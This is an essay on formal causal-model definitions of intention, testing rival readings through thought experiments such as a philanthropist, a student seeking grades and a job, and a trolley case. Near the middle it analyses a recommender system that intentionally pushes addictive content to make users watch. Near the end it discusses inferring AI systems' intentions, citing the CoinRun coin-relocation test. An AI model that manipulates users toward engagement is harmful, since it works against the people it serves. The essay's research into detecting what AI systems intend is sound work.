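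Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner give several reasons for letting the modeller choose the reference set. An agent may have too many options to check. People often compare what they are doing with doing nothing, or with what everyone expects them to do, but someone who deliberately does nothing needs a different comparison. They also suggest including the option that society considers moral, as in the rescuer's case, and more generally the options that seem appropriate from different points of view. They acknowledge that letting the modeller choose may seem to leave room for "rather ad hoc choices", and that people may disagree about which model is right.

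The charge has some force, because the examples justify leaving out programme 2, or including the rescue of Tom and Jim, by pointing to the answer we want. This doesn't help someone trying to find out what an agent intended. Choosing the reference set by social expectations is also odd. If most donors chose programme 2, it might become the default, and Daniel would then no longer intend to support clinics, even though his beliefs, preferences and options had not changed.

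A better defence is that a reason for acting is a reason to do one thing rather than another. Daniel chose programme 1 over programme 2 for the sake of the schools, and over doing nothing for the sake of both the schools and the clinics. These explanations are compatible. But if we put both alternatives in one reference set and ask for a single answer, the comparison with the closest alternative can obscure the reasons for acting at all.

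We could instead compare the action with each alternative separately, and count an outcome as intended if it passes in any comparison. The philanthropist then intends to support both schools and clinics, the rescuer intends to save George and protect his shoes, and the job seeker intends to earn money and impress his girlfriend. These are the answers Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner want for Daniel and the rescuer, and we don't need to choose a different reference set for each case.

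### Two readings of Definition 6

The 2024 definition allows this approach if we read its minimality condition in a certain way. As the spy's signal showed, the wording leaves open which alternatives we should use to check whether a smaller set would have been enough:

- On the *separate reading*, no smaller set may make the same alternative good enough.
- On the *joint reading*, no smaller set may make any alternative good enough.

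On the stricter, joint reading, Daniel intends to support only schools, as he does under the 2018 definition when the reference set contains every option. On the separate reading, he intends to support both schools and clinics.

The appendix to Ward and colleagues' paper supports the separate reading, since it restates the 2018 definition with a single alternative. Their theorem about actual causes doesn't show which reading is correct, because any set that is minimal on the joint reading is also minimal on the separate one.

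The separate reading can give absurd answers if the reference set contains terrible options. Suppose someone walks to a shop for milk. The milk is worth 3 and the walk is worth −1, so the trip is worth 2. The shopper could instead have stayed at home or shot a neighbour, Tom, whose death would be worth −1,000. If the shopper shoots at Tom but we guarantee both the milk and Tom's survival, the result is worth 3, which is more than the trip's 2. Neither guarantee is enough alone, so on the separate reading, the shopper went out partly to keep Tom alive. The joint reading avoids this because staying at home with guaranteed milk is also worth 3, so the milk alone is a minimal set.

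Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner run into a similar problem when they define praise. If Bob does nothing and Tom lives, a comparison with shooting Tom would give Bob full credit for Tom's survival. They therefore compare an action only with the default. For intention, it would be better to compare the action with every option the agent seriously considered. This would exclude shooting Tom, but it could include programme 2 and the rescue of Tom and Jim. With this restriction, the separate reading seems the best way to use Definition 6 when an agent has more than two options, though it requires evidence about what the agent considered.

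### Equally good options

The choice of reading also matters when options tie. In Ward and colleagues' original recommender example, nobody falls asleep and the recommender gets 1 if the user watches. It therefore gets 1 whether it shows everyone addictive content or matches each user's preference for comedy or drama.

Ward and colleagues conclude that a recommender showing addictive content intentionally causes users to watch, because any other policy would be just as good if users were guaranteed to watch. But a policy of matching users' preferences is just as good even without that guarantee. On the joint reading, the empty set of guaranteed outcomes therefore meets the condition, so no larger set can be minimal and the recommender intends nothing. The longer version of the 2018 definition has the same problem with the diner who could have ordered either pie or tart.

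The separate reading limits this problem. When the alternative is to match users' preferences, the recommender still intends nothing, which makes sense because it had no reason to prefer addictive content. But showing only comedy is worth 0.5, and guaranteeing that users who prefer drama watch raises this to 1. The recommender therefore intentionally causes those users to watch. Comparing with showing only drama gives the same result for users who prefer comedy. The separate reading therefore gives Ward and colleagues' answer as long as the reference set also contains some worse policies.

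The joint reading still fails if we break the tie. Suppose addictive content earns an extra 0.01 from advertising, so it is worth 1.01. Matching preferences would be just as good if we guaranteed the extra income, so the income is a minimal set by itself. Guaranteeing that users watch is not enough, because every alternative is then worth only 1. The joint reading therefore implies that the recommender intends to earn the extra 0.01 but not to get anyone to watch.

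The behavioural definition handles exact ties better. Guaranteeing nothing cannot change an agent's policy, so the empty set never passes. If we guarantee the diner a slice of pie, the diner will order the tart instead, which shows that the diner ordered the pie in order to get it. But the behavioural definition has the same problem as the joint reading when there is a close rival. If we guarantee the schools, Daniel switches to programme 2, and if we guarantee only the clinics, he stays with programme 1. We would conclude that he intends to support only schools. To find out whether he also cares about the clinics, we would have to make programme 2 unavailable and test him again.

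### A student who wants good grades and a job

The choice of variables can cause problems even when an agent has only two options. In an example that Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner credit to Sander Beckers, a student can study for an exam or not. If she studies, she will get good grades, which will get her a job. The grades and the job each add 10 to her utility and studying subtracts 1, so her total is 19 if she studies and 0 if she doesn't.

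She intends to get good grades but not to get a job, even though either benefit would be enough reason to study. If she doesn't study and we guarantee only the job, she gets 10, which is less than 19. If we guarantee good grades instead, the job follows and she gets 20. The grades are therefore a minimal set by themselves, and no minimal set contains the job.

The 2024 definition gives the same result because the example has only one setting and the inequality is the same. The behavioural definition also gives this result, since the student would stop studying if the grades were guaranteed, but not if only the job were guaranteed.

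Minimal sets worked for Alice's three reasons for donating because we could guarantee each benefit without the others. Here, guaranteeing the grades also provides the job. *Identifying Intended Effects with Causal Models* discusses a similar difficulty with people who exercise, who may do so to be fit or to live longer as a result. The paper suggests blocking one effect, for example by banning athletes from competitions to find out whether they train to win medals. But blocking the job wouldn't reveal that the student wants it, because she would still study for the grades.

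The result depends on how much she values the grades for their own sake. If they were only a way to get the job, studying would be worth 9. Guaranteeing either the job or the grades would then be enough to stop her studying, so she would intend both. The job stops counting as intended once she values the grades enough to study even with the job guaranteed. This is hard to accept, because she would still study for the job alone, however much she enjoys getting good grades.

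Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner solve this by adding a variable for the sense of accomplishment that good grades give her. The feeling is now worth 10, and the grades matter only because they lead to this feeling and the job. If she doesn't study, guaranteeing either the feeling or the job gives her 10, and guaranteeing both gives her 20. The two form a minimal set, so she intends both. She still intends to get good grades, because they remain a minimal set by themselves.

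### Which variables may we add?

The new variable didn't remove any of the student's intentions, and no new variable can if it leaves the results of interventions on the old ones unchanged. Any set that was minimal is still minimal, because neither it nor any of its subsets has changed in value. Splitting chance more finely can add or remove intentions, but adding a variable of this kind can only add them. This is a good reason to give everything the agent values its own variable.

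We can't add just any variable, though. Halpern and Hitchcock (2011), in *Actual Causation and the Art of Modeling*, say that no set of variables is uniquely correct for finding what caused an event, but that we can still defend some choices and criticise others. For example, two variables should not represent logically related events. If one variable records whether Martha says hello and another records whether she says it loudly, the model allows a meaningless intervention in which she says hello loudly without saying hello.

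This rule excludes "winning by running", so we can't use that variable to make the runner's win count as intended. The rule allows the student's sense of accomplishment as a variable if it means a feeling that could have come from something other than good grades, but not if it means a feeling that results from good grades.

Halpern and Hitchcock also suggest checking whether the answer changes as we add more variables. If it stops changing, we have a strong reason to accept the model, but if it keeps changing, a lawyer could reasonably object to a model that stops at a convenient point. The student's case passes this test in one respect. Once her sense of accomplishment has its own variable, adding another, such as her future salary, will not change the verdict that she intends to get the job.

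The verdict also depends on which variables affect utility, and how. In Ashton's model of the plane bombing, the insurance payout is worth 100 to the owner and going shopping instead of planting the bomb is worth 1. If the payout is worth 100 however it comes about, the owner intends both the payout and the explosion, because guaranteeing either would make shopping the better option. Ashton also considers a utility function in which a payout without an explosion is worth nothing. Suppose a payout is worth 100 after any explosion. The owner then still intends the explosion, because guaranteeing it would bring the payout as well and make shopping the better option. But the owner no longer intends the payout, because an owner who went shopping with only the payout guaranteed would get just 1.

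This is the wrong utility function for someone who wants only the money, and Ashton points out that the owner would presumably prefer to be paid without an explosion. But Ashton also asks whether it makes sense to assign utilities to impossible situations, and whether doing so covertly puts causal information into the utility function. Both definitions require such utilities, so a modeller who considers only what could happen may leave out information that decides the answer.

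### Hitting a man and killing him

In the looped trolley case, the verdict can depend on a single variable. If the model separates being hit from dying, the bystander intends to hit the man on the track but not to kill him, because his death alone would not stop the trolley.

Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner also consider a model with only two variables, one for whether the man dies and one for whether the trolley stops. In this model, his death stops the trolley. If he dies without the bystander pulling the lever, the five survive, so leaving the lever alone is as good as pulling it. The bystander therefore intends to kill him. (This relies on accepting a tie, but if pulling the lever has a small cost, leaving it alone is strictly better.)

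This doesn't contradict the claim that adding variables can't remove intentions, because the models differ on what would happen if we intervened to make the man die. The trolley would stop in the two-variable model but not in the three-variable one. In the smaller model, "dies" means "is hit and killed", whereas in the larger one he could die of a heart attack before the trolley reached him.

The larger model describes the track better, because the man's body stops the trolley and would do so even if he survived. Halpern and Hitchcock say that once we have chosen the variables, the world determines the correct equations, and no real intervention that merely killed the man would stop the trolley.

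However, separating events like this may make it too easy to deny an intention to kill. Someone who shoots a guard to get through a door could claim to have intended only that the guard stop blocking the way. Philosophers call this the problem of closeness. The excuse works whenever the agent needs only an effect that comes just before the death. It doesn't work for Louis, because his inheritance depends on Rufus being dead, not just on Rufus being hit by the blast.

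The consequences for legal responsibility may be smaller than they seem. Under Ashton's definition, the guard's death would still be obliquely intended if the shot was almost certain to be fatal, and so would the death of the man on the track.

### What the agent itself distinguishes

Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner say that the smaller trolley model is appropriate if the bystander can't imagine hitting the man without killing him. This suggests a general defence of both definitions, which is that their verdicts depend on the variables for the same reason that they depend on the agent's beliefs. Intention depends on how the agent sees the situation, so the model should contain the distinctions that the agent makes. A bystander who thinks of the hit and the death as a single event intends that event, while one who hopes that the man will somehow survive intends only the hit.

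This defence works well for the trolley case but less well for the student. She may never have thought of her sense of accomplishment as separate from her grades, and she would still be studying partly to get a job. In her case the definitions are at fault, because they give the wrong answer for a model that describes her situation correctly.

The defence also requires evidence about which distinctions an agent makes. We could ask the bystander, or offer a free cushion for the front of the trolley that would save the man's life but still let his body stop the trolley. A bystander who accepts the cushion distinguishes being hit from dying. We would learn less from a refusal, because the bystander might not see the difference or might not care whether the man dies.

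Halpern and Piermont (2024), in *Subjective Causality*, give a more systematic way to infer someone's causal model from their preferences. They prove that if the person's preferences between interventions satisfy certain axioms, we can find a causal model, probabilities and utilities that explain them. They also work out when the causal model is unique. For example, suppose the bystander cares whether the man dies but, in a fully specified situation, is indifferent between making the trolley hit the man and making it hit him while also making sure he dies. We can infer that the bystander thinks the hit would kill the man.

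But this method requires us to list the variables first. It also assumes that people can rank all the interventions, including one in which the trolley hits the man and he survives. A bystander who can't imagine that may have no preference about it. That would be some evidence for using one variable, but it would also mean that the theorem doesn't apply.

The theorem about robust agents that Ward and colleagues cite doesn't guarantee that we can recover the part of a trained system's model we need from its behaviour. Richens and Everitt (2024), in *Robust agents learn causal world models*, prove it only for tasks in which the agent's decision doesn't affect the parts of the environment that determine its utility, such as classifying images. An intended outcome has to lie on a path from the decision to the utility, so the theorem doesn't cover it.

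*General agents contain world models* (2025) shows that we can extract a world model from a sufficiently general agent's policy if we know the agent's goal. *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (2026) extends this work to agents that see only part of their environment. But when we want to infer an agent's intentions, we usually don't know its goal. A model that predicts the environment correctly also doesn't show which events the agent treats as a single event.

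We can learn more by separating events that normally occur together, as researchers did in CoinRun by moving the coin away from the end of the level. We could put a system in charge of a simulated trolley and vary whether the man survives being hit. If the system's behavior changes, the system distinguishes the hit from the death. If its behavior stays the same, it may treat them as a single event or give no weight to his death, and we would have to look inside the system to find out which.
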